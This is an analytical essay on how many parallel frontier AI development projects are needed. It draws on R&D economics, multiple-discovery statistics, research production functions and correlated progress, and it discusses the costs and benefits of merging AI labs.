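Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. Adding more prototypes beyond two saves more time but raises the total cost. Three prototypes are best if avoiding a month's delay is worth $1 million, and five are best if it's worth $5 million.

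*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), a memo that preceded the article, concluded that parallel work makes most sense when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third depends on how well small training runs predict the results of large ones. If the predictions are good, a company can compare dozens of ideas for a small fraction of the cost of the final model. Otherwise, only a full-sized model can serve as a prototype.

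Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. Building up to three in sequence and stopping at the first good one has an expected cost of $80.4 million. This is cheaper than any of the parallel plans, but it takes 65.7 months on average.

In Scherer's later calculations, the best number of attempts depends strongly on the value of success. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of succeeding, and success brings in $25,000 a year until the 25th year. If all attempts must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which leaves a 34% chance that they all fail. Aiming for a 90% chance of success would require 230 attempts and earn less. If the attempts can run over four years, the best plan allows for up to 264, and the chance of success rises to 93%, but the average development time nearly doubles.

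In the Manhattan Project, the most famous real case, US officials initially backed five ways of producing material for a bomb, expecting each to cost about $100 million. In December 1941, centrifuges were one of the two methods that looked best, but they proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year. The other four methods went into production. If officials had backed only their favourite, they would have had roughly an even chance of picking the wrong one.

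Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, point out that a parallel strategy can insure against failure, keep options open and give managers better information before they choose. If people are slow to learn which approach is best, that favours keeping more approaches going for longer, because stopping one early is more likely to be a mistake. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, looked at 21 real projects and found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the managers' choices and how they turned out.

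These calculations give the number of attempts that a single sensible buyer would pay for, but a competitive market may supply a different number. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a probability model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms can duplicate too much.

### Evidence from programming contests

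Dahan and Mendelson (2001) modeled rival development efforts as random draws from a distribution of possible quality. Under this model, the best result should improve as more rivals join. But people may try less hard when they have more rivals, because they are less likely to win. For this reason, some economic models imply that the ideal contest has only two competitors.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested these ideas with records from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided the hundreds of entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed mainly against others in their room, and gave every room at the same level the same problems. Room sizes varied, largely because the entrants didn't divide evenly into twenties and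 some never turned up, so the researchers could compare results on the same problem between rooms with different numbers of rivals. They adjusted for the skill of the people in each room and had 9,661 observations, covering 645 problems between 2001 and 2007.

Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. So people seemed to do worse with more rivals, but having more attempts to choose from roughly offset the effect on the best score.

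The effect of adding competitors depended heavily on the type of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single area, such as geometry or sorting, and could be solved by a standard method. On these, each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. The rest combined several areas, and contestants had to work out their own approach. On these, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that contests should be open to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain.

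The gain is small, about 11 points for five extra competitors, but the number of competitors also varied little. Almost every room had between 15 and 20 people, and going from 15 to 20 draws from a normal distribution should raise the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for going from two draws to three. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a field with two leading teams would benefit from a third. Its competitors were also individual programmers working for 75 minutes, not companies spending billions of dollars. The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that more teams help when nobody knows the right approach, but may only hinder one another when everybody knows it.

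### Inferring the number from multiple discovery

All the methods so far need a guess about how likely a team is to succeed. One might base that guess on how often several people have made the same discovery independently. If this happens often, a typical discovery must have had more than enough people looking for it, and if it hardly ever happens, most discoveries probably depended on one person or group.

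*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases from 1420 to 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have invented the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), and the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) credits him with finding 261 examples. Merton (1963) noted that several people had independently noticed this pattern over the previous century and a half, including inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

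*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's proposal that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". On this view, every discovery is potentially a multiple, including those with only one known discoverer.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton analysed the lists with a simple model of chance. Suppose that, on average, μ people or teams would find a given discovery if they all worked without hearing of one another's success. If their successes are independent and each is unlikely, the number who find it follows a Poisson distribution:

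probability of exactly k discoverers = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Dividing the probability of two discoverers by the probability of one gives

doubles / singletons = μ/2

so at μ = 1 there are half as many doubles as singletons, and at μ = 4 there are twice as many. For multiples of every size together to outnumber singletons, as Merton's hypothesis seems to require, μ must be above about 1.26. The model also gives the share of discoveries that nobody makes, e^(−μ), which is 37% at μ = 1. No historical list could include those.

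μ is the number of teams multiplied by each team's chance of success, p, so it can be converted into a team count. Suppose ten teams work in a field and it produces half as many doubles as singletons. Then μ = 1, and each team has about a 10% chance of making any given discovery. For a 90% chance that at least one team makes it, e^(−μ) must equal 0.1, which gives μ = 2.3, so the field needs 23 teams. This method is useful because it estimates p from the field's own record.

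The lists can't be used to calculate the ratio. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a collection of examples shows only that multiples are possible. To learn how common they are, one has to count how many of all the discoveries in a field are multiples, and the people who compiled the lists weren't trying to do that. Famous cases are also easier to find than obscure ones.

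It is also unclear what counts as the same discovery. Two people may reach the same idea in different ways and describe it in different words, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that social scientists have argued for decades about where to draw the line. A generous definition produces many more doubles, because it groups together inventions that differ substantially, such as the five steamboats.

Some duplicates also go unrecorded because researchers often drop their work when they hear that somebody has beaten them to a result. Lists and more careful counts both miss these cases.

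Clancy gathers several of those careful counts, and their figures are much lower than one might expect from the famous lists. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a roughly 2.5% chance of being beaten on any given project. In structural biology, where almost every team deposits its finished protein models in one database, two or more teams independently worked out 2.9% of the proteins. Official disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

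Putting 2.9% into the Poisson model gives μ ≈ 0.06. By the calculation above, structural biology would need nearly 40 times as many teams for a 90% chance that somebody solves any given protein within a similar period. That sounds absurd, and the most likely source of the error is the assumption that μ is the same for every discovery. Interest is concentrated on a few proteins. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins in one dataset attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

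A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 90 out of every 100 possible discoveries are obscure, with μ = 0.1, and ten are obviously important, with μ = 4. On average the field makes about 8.9 singletons, 1.9 doubles and 2.0 triples. The ratio of doubles to singletons implies that μ = 0.42. In the Poisson model the ratio of triples to doubles should be μ/3, which here implies that μ = 3.2. The first estimate suggests that the field has far too few teams and the second that it has plenty, but neither matches the true μ of any discovery in the field.

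Real data seem to have this problem. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) examines 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that displaced earlier work, and treats papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. The number of versions per discovery had a long tail, with more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. This measure is loose because two papers can replace the same predecessor in quite different ways. The paper nonetheless argues that the result supports Merton's broader claim that discoveries arise from their circumstances, even though his mathematics was wrong. *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (Simonton, 1986) examines another model of the same phenomenon, by Brannigan and Wanner.

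More important ideas are more likely to be duplicated, which may be the most useful finding for estimating how many teams are needed. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by somebody else, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which he considers plausible for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are an exception. Few people work on them, so if one person gives up, the next attempt could be decades away.

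Isolated groups also tend to diverge in what they study. Clancy describes how the First World War split science into two camps, whose papers became less alike each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a type of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Two isolated groups may therefore explore more ideas between them than two groups in constant contact, but each is also a less reliable backup for the other.

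### Putting in numbers for AI

None of this research set out to count AI projects, so anyone who applies it to AI has to choose the inputs. One way to avoid guessing p is to turn the first formula round, and ask how good each project would have to be for the existing number to be enough:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

About ten developers are within a year of the frontier. If they were independent, each would need at least a 21% chance of making a particular breakthrough for there to be a 90% chance that at least one of them makes it. If only the two leaders could realistically do it, each would need a 68% chance. The present field is therefore roughly large enough if each company has about a 20% chance, but more than four times as many companies would be needed if each has a 5% chance.

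Leads are harder to use because models that fit the same average lead can predict different effects from adding projects. If leads now average three months among ten projects, that fits an exponential model in which a project working alone would take an average of two and a quarter years to reach the next milestone. It fits equally well with a normal model in which finishing dates have a standard deviation of about five and a half months. If the number of projects rose to 100, the average lead would fall to about eight days in the exponential model, but only to two months in the normal one.

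## Does dividing research among more projects speed it up or slow it down?

The effect of a new project depends a lot on whether it brings new staff and chips or takes them from existing projects, and most real cases are a mixture. A start-up with new funding still hires researchers away from other companies and bids for chips that others would have bought. When chips are scarce, a new project mostly divides up existing resources, even though its money is new. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give a similar warning about measuring research by spending. Twice the money may not buy twice the research, because heavy demand pushes up prices and the last researcher hired may be less productive than average.

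### The research production function

Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. λ, the parallel exponent, measures how much faster research goes when more of it happens at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, partly because people duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

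*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI by treating A as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given level of ability takes less computing to train. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

To multiply the rate of progress by some factor, a field has to multiply its effort by that factor raised to the power 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort, and increasing it tenfold takes a hundred times.

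| λ | Gain in rate from doubling effort | Effort needed to double the rate | Effort needed for ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.4 | 32% | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 68% | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| 1 | 100% | 2 times | 10 times |

Suppose five equal projects share everything they learn, and a sixth joins them with entirely new resources. At λ = 0.5, the field speeds up by about 10%. If the sixth project instead keeps its findings secret and never catches up with the others, it does not advance the frontier.

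### How well does anyone know λ?

Published values cover most of the range in the table, and the low values have very different implications from the high ones. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled earlier economic studies and found an average of about 0.2. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research effort by labour. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that some results were more likely to be published than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75 for the whole economy, based on earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

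λ is hard to estimate because research effort and technology have usually grown together. According to Erdil and colleagues, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. If both grow steadily, the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β, which here is about 0.27. That ratio fits a world where λ is 1 and β is 3.7. It fits equally well if λ is 0.5 and β is 1.8, so that parallel work is much less productive but ideas aren't getting harder to find nearly as fast.

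Separating the two requires periods when effort and technology moved differently, and the American data have few of these. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data about as informative as three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference.

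Computer chess gives a more precise estimate. Stockfish is a free chess program improved by volunteers, who test proposed changes on a public network. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests a day and inferred the program's efficiency from its playing strength. Because the number of tests rose and fell fairly independently of progress, they could estimate λ separately, at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. But people may run more tests when the program looks ready to improve, which would bias the estimate, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

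The data provide very little information about λ in fields closer to frontier AI. Erdil and colleagues estimate it at 1.41 for computer vision, with a 90% range of 0.29 to 6.02, and at 1.48 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with a range of 0.27 to 6.65. Each estimate combines a vague initial guess with a single figure for average progress.

It's also hard to know what to count as effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counts of published papers miss ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities to companies, while counts of a company's own staff and chips leave out the outside research it uses. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. Until companies do,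 any value of λ for frontier AI is mostly a guess based on other fields.

### Ten small projects or one large one

Suppose a government could fund one large project or divide the same resources equally among ten smaller projects that never learn from one another. At λ = 0.5, each small project would advance at 0.1^0.5, or 32%, of the large project's rate. With constant resources, a small project would take 3.2 years to get as far as the large one gets in a year. This ratio doesn't depend on β, because projects of both sizes have to find the same ideas.

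Dividing research among projects slows progress less when λ is low. At λ = 0.2, each small project would advance at 63% of the large one's rate, because the large project's extra resources would mostly go to waste. At λ = 1, each would advance at only 10% of the large one's rate.

Few real projects are completely isolated, though. Suppose each of the ten can use a fraction s of the others' work as if it were its own. Its effective effort is then 0.1 + 0.9s of the total. If s is a quarter, a small project advances at 57% of the large project's rate, and if s is a half, at 74%. If the ten share everything immediately, they advance as fast as the large project, as long as they duplicate each other's work no more than its own teams would.

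Several small projects might even go faster than one large one. Whether they do depends partly on why λ is below 1, which the equation doesn't specify. If it's because there are only so many good ideas to test, ten companies that share everything will run into the same limit as one. But if it's because large organisations are hard to manage, small projects avoid some of the problem. If ten projects each advanced at 32% of the large project's rate, never duplicated work and shared every result, together they would advance at 3.2 times its rate. Nobody should expect anything close to that, but it shows that a low λ is not by itself an argument for merging.

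*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a small experiment with parallel AI researchers. A single automated laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, which took 50.6 hours and cost $92. Three laboratories then wrote 40 papers each, working at the same time and sharing their papers. The three laboratories reached higher accuracy sooner, but their total cost was $280, about three times as much. They sometimes tested similar ideas because a laboratory couldn't learn from another's experiment until the results were out. The experiment added resources along with laboratories, so it doesn't show whether three laboratories on a third of the budget each would have beaten one.

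Dividing resources can also help when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose there are ten possible approaches, only one works, and the large project needs a year of full effort to test each one. If it tries them one at a time, it will find the right one in 5.5 years on average. If ten small projects each take a different approach, one of them is sure to succeed after 10^λ years. That's 3.2 years at λ = 0.5, but ten years at λ = 1. The two plans take about the same time when λ is 0.74, which is close to the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

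A single company could copy this plan by setting up ten internal teams and leaving them alone. The case for separate projects here is therefore that people who run a large project tend to have a favourite approach, and may stop the teams working on the other nine before their 3.2 years are up.

### How much research can happen at once?

In an online exchange about a hypothetical company staffed by AI researchers, one critic objected that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same twenty insights fifty times each. The critic also thought that assigning work and combining results would get disproportionately harder as the number of groups grew.

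How serious this is depends on how many ideas are ready to be found. Suppose each group picks one of M equally good ideas at random.

| Ideas available (M) | Different ideas found by 1,000 groups | Gain from doubling to 2,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | none |
| 1,000 | 632 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 952 | 90% |

A central manager who gave every group a different idea would raise the figure in the middle row from 632 to 1,000. In the other two rows, a manager would hardly help, because the groups either find all the ideas anyway or rarely choose the same one. The table also suggests that λ can change within a field. It is close to 1 when there are many more ideas than groups, and falls towards zero as the groups use up the ideas they can currently reach.

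The reply to the critic was that the AI researchers in this scenario were also more capable than people and worked 50 times as fast. If λ is 0.4, having 50 times as many workers has only about the same effect as making each worker five times faster, but the 50-fold gain in speed comes on top of that. So even heavy duplication would leave a large speed-up, as long as faster thinking leads to faster research.

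In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, goes further than the critic and says the standard equation is flawed even if λ is low. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives ten times the speed, however much effort there already is. Under this equation, enough researchers could therefore make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short.

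His counterexample is the task of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in the next ten minutes. They would have to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, and each round depends on the one before. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

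Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that covers anything that helps people or machines divide up research, do the pieces at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. His AI example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one research project can use more computing power. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw resources or the technology for using them in parallel. Suppose a field gets a hundred times as many researchers but has the technology to use only four times as many. At λ = 0.5, its rate of progress doubles, whereas the standard equation predicts a tenfold increase.

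He thinks raw resources have usually been the scarcer of the two, so models of past growth lost little accuracy by leaving out the limit. But leaving it out could matter a great deal if AI automates research and the number of researchers explodes.

Trammell gives two main reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but shortening each run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can coordinate, which means avoiding duplicate plans, learning from one another's results and spreading out over the promising directions.

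AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy of an AI can start with everything the existing one has learned, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research from humans. After that, further gains would have to come from improving parallelization technology, which is itself a research problem with the same kind of limits.

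How Trammell's limit affects takeoff speed depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. In standard models of takeoff, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If parallelization technology keeps pace with the number of researchers, the limit changes nothing. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may speed up AI progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

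Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen. He says hardly anyone has studied the question and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see how much they achieve in a fixed time. He also notes that AI could speed up research in ways that avoid the limit. For example, each AI researcher could become more intelligent, or groups of them could think in more varied ways, although copies of one model currently share many biases.

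His argument has implications for the number of projects, though that isn't its subject. If coordination is what limits a project, a company that already has more AI researchers than it can use would gain little by absorbing a rival. The same researchers might accomplish more under separate management, as long as each company's results reach the others. Dividing the field wouldn't remove the limit set by serial depth, because a six-month training run takes six months no matter how many companies there are, but ten companies could do ten different runs at the same time.

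### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers mostly learn what works by training models, so a shortage of chips can slow a project even when it has plenty of good ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

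The researchers estimated that AI progress would go only 2 to 20 times faster, although the company's thinking capacity would go up 900-fold. These estimates imply a λ between 0.10 and 0.44 if all the extra thinking counts as parallel effort. Most of the researchers named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

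These low values mostly reflect a shortage of one input, so they don't show what would happen if chips and researchers grew together. The sample is tiny, and Forethought found the participants through its professional contacts. The researchers stressed how unsure they were.

The participants disagreed about how far extra thinking could make up for a lack of chips. AIs doing research could remove subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and choose better ones. One participant thought the best experiments were worth far more than the rest, so better choices might help a lot. Another thought human researchers were already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limited how much better anyone could get. Cunningham and colleagues also leave open how much AI research depends on having more chips as well as better AI.

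How well small projects can do research depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. The interviewees said that coding time, rather than a lack of chips, usually limited small experiments. A project with a tenth of the chips could still run many of these. But some methods only work on large models. One researcher's example was training models on human ratings of their answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. If testing an idea takes all of a large project's chips for a month, a project with a tenth as many needs at least ten months. Ten isolated projects could all discard a good method because none of them had the chips to test it on a large enough model.

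### What would happen if the projects merged?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that pooling all Western computing power in a single project would speed up AI development, but they list several things that might cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean less innovation. The merger might also provoke China into trying to slow American development, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Or China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently.

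They say it isn't clear how these effects add up, and they describe the piece as a rough research note. Overall, they guess that a single project would be bad, but mainly because it would concentrate power.

We can use computing power to estimate roughly how much merging projects would speed up research. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had access to about 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI, the largest of them. If chips stand in for all research resources and the companies start out isolated, a merged project would go 88% faster than OpenAI at λ = 0.5, or 29% faster at λ = 0.2. If OpenAI already benefits from half of the others' research, the gain at λ = 0.5 falls to 25%. Bureaucracy that made the merged project 20% less productive would cancel that gain. The gain could also be smaller because these companies use many of their chips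 to serve customers, and a merged project might have to keep doing so.

Some online commenters on the piece expect a merger to slow progress greatly. One rejected the Manhattan Project as a counterexample because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb beforehand, so it created a field rather than merging one. The commenter pointed instead to nuclear fusion, saying that there were many projects in the 1960s and people were learning quickly, but progress became very slow after the field centralised.

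Another commenter replied that fusion research may have centralised because fusion was hard, and that the recent boom in fusion companies came from better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, which weren't available in the 1960s. The first commenter answered that supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, had won most of the funding for half a century, so better designs may have gone undiscovered. Nobody can check this without building those designs, so fusion is weak evidence about mergers in general, though it illustrates well how a single funder could reduce ten approaches to one.

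Another objection was that two teams with identical chips can progress at very different rates, depending on thousands of small decisions. If one of several companies is badly run, the others carry on, whereas with only one project, all progress depends on how well its managers do.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a merger that would also bring in new resources. A coalition of democratic countries would pay one or more companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. Governments could promise to buy chips years ahead, and could get power stations and data centres built faster than companies can. If the computing power used in the largest runs would otherwise triple or quadruple every year, a tenfold increase would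 put the project 20 to 25 months ahead of that trend.

The note's author accepts that a merger would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly make that trade to give the developers more control, including the ability to stop and start. A project with a long lead could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken. Hadshar and Davidson make the same argument about an American lead over China. A merger could therefore make takeoff start sooner and last longer.

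That depends on the project using its lead to slow down. The 2026 note presents the whole plan tentatively, and lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the plan's possible drawbacks. Hadshar and Davidson also warn that if a government merges its AI companies to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

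## How does correlated progress change the count?

The calculations so far have mostly treated AI projects as independent, which they aren't. If one project has a good year, the others probably will too. Correlation measures how closely their results move together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always rise and fall in step).

### The effective number of projects

Suppose each of N projects makes an uncertain amount of progress in a year. Every project's progress has the same variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and the average correlation between two projects is ρ. The variance of their average progress combines N variances and N(N − 1) shared terms, each worth ρσ² on average:

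variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For M fully independent projects, it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of projects, which is how many independent ones would even out good and bad luck equally well:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten projects at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent projects. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2, however many projects there are.

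| Actual projects | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.11 |

If a single project's yearly progress typically fluctuates by 50%, the average of ten independent projects fluctuates by 16%. If the projects are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the average of ten fluctuates by 37%, and the average of a thousand by 35%.

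An unusual project therefore raises the effective number more than another ordinary one does. Adding an eleventh project to the ten at ρ = 0.5 raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83 if the new project is equally correlated with the others, and to 2.16 if its results are unrelated to theirs.

The formula is about averages, and it can be badly wrong about the chance that at least one project succeeds. In the earlier example, each team has a 5% chance of success, but all the teams share an approach with only a 60% chance of being workable. The correlation between two teams' successes is small, at less than 0.04. Under the formula, 450 such teams are equivalent to 27 independent ones, which would have a 75% chance of at least one success, but the real chance is 60% because every team fails if the shared approach is unworkable.

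### Shorter leads and shared surprises

Correlation also affects the size of leads. The date a project reaches some capability can be modeled as an average date plus two random parts, one shared by all projects and one specific to that project. The shared part covers events like a late chip release, which delays everyone, and the specific part covers events like a company wasting six months on a bad idea. The shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance in arrival dates.

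The lead depends only on the differences between projects, so the shared part cancels out. The average lead is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the projects were independent. With five projects and normally distributed dates with a standard deviation of one year, the average lead falls from 0.67 years at ρ = 0 to 0.47 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.21 at ρ = 0.9.

But the shared part still moves the date on which anybody arrives, and with fewer truly separate attempts, that date becomes harder to predict.

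| Correlation among five projects | Effective number | Average lead | Standard deviation of the first arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.67 years | 0.67 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.47 years | 0.85 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.21 years | 0.97 years |

Correlated progress keeps AI projects closer together but makes the field's overall progress less steady. If a new training method gives every company two years' worth of progress within the same few months, no company gains much of a lead, but the most advanced AI still improves abruptly.

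This is why a short lead is poor evidence of smooth progress. An average lead of three months among ten projects is consistent with a standard deviation of about five and a half months if the projects are independent, but nearly eighteen months if ρ = 0.9. The gaps between companies can't be used to tell these cases apart, because they contain no information about the variation the projects share. Estimating that variation requires looking at how steadily the frontier has moved.

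### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious source of correlation is that almost all AI developers use the same basic recipe. Researchers at Google published the transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017, and nearly all leading language models still use some version of it. Developers train a large transformer to predict text, then train it further on tasks and human preferences. If this recipe stops producing better models, all the developers who rely on it will get stuck.

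Chips are another common factor. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a manufacturing problem there would slow many projects in the same year, and a better supply tends to help everyone at once. Projects don't all rely on the same chips, though. Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

Papers and staff carry specific findings from one project to another. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with a paper on how it trained the model, which any competitor could read. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines. People who change jobs can also bring knowledge that seldom reaches a paper, such as which expensive experiments failed. That saves the new employer money, but it may stop anyone from retrying a failed idea under better conditions.

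A developer can also train its model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. This can help a follower catch up without rediscovering what the leader knows. But a follower that depends on the leader's outputs is a poor backup, because it has nothing new to learn from them if the leader stalls. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for its November 2026 models, which reports stronger protections against unauthorised distillation.

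Shared benchmarks push companies towards the same goals, and they can also make progress look more correlated than it is. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate some models' abilities. Open-weight developers seem to do this more. If ten companies optimise for the same benchmark, their scores will rise together even if their models' other abilities don't.

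These sources of correlation work at different speeds. A chip shortage affects everyone immediately, while a new idea may take months to spread through papers, staff moves and distillation. Two companies' progress may therefore look fairly independent from month to month but almost completely correlated over three years. Because ρ depends on the period measured, an estimate means little unless it states that period.

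### Do the models make the same mistakes?

One way to look for dependence is to compare models' wrong answers. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time.

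Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Struber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a new measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. By this measure, mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

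Some of this agreement may not come from dependence between the projects. Some mistakes are easy for anyone to make, and when several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. Similar products also don't prove that the research behind them is equally dependent, since two companies could reach nearly identical models by different routes and two years apart. These figures therefore can't serve as ρ in the formula. They do suggest that competing models would share blind spots, so if companies use them as researchers, ten automated laboratories might overlook the same good idea.

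### What growing secrecy changes

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the make-up of its training data in 2020, but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Openness has become uneven across models. Epoch AI has a confident estimate of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, but only a speculative one for GPT-5 and none for Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro.

Secrecy slows the spread of ideas through papers and distillation, and contracts can slow staff moves between projects a little. But secrecy doesn't remove the correlation that comes from using the same recipe or facing the same chip shortage. If secrecy lowered the correlation among five projects from 0.9 to 0.5, with the same one-year spread in arrival dates, the average lead would rise from two and a half months to nearly six, and the effective number of projects would rise from 1.1 to 1.7.

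The higher effective number describes the average of the five projects, so it doesn't imply a smoother frontier. Once the projects stop sharing, the frontier depends on the best single one. Greater secrecy could therefore increase the variety among projects, lengthen leads and make progress at the frontier less smooth.

The public record contains only faint signs of this. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and by four months in the first five months of 2026. A change of one month could easily come from the timing of a few releases.

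### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

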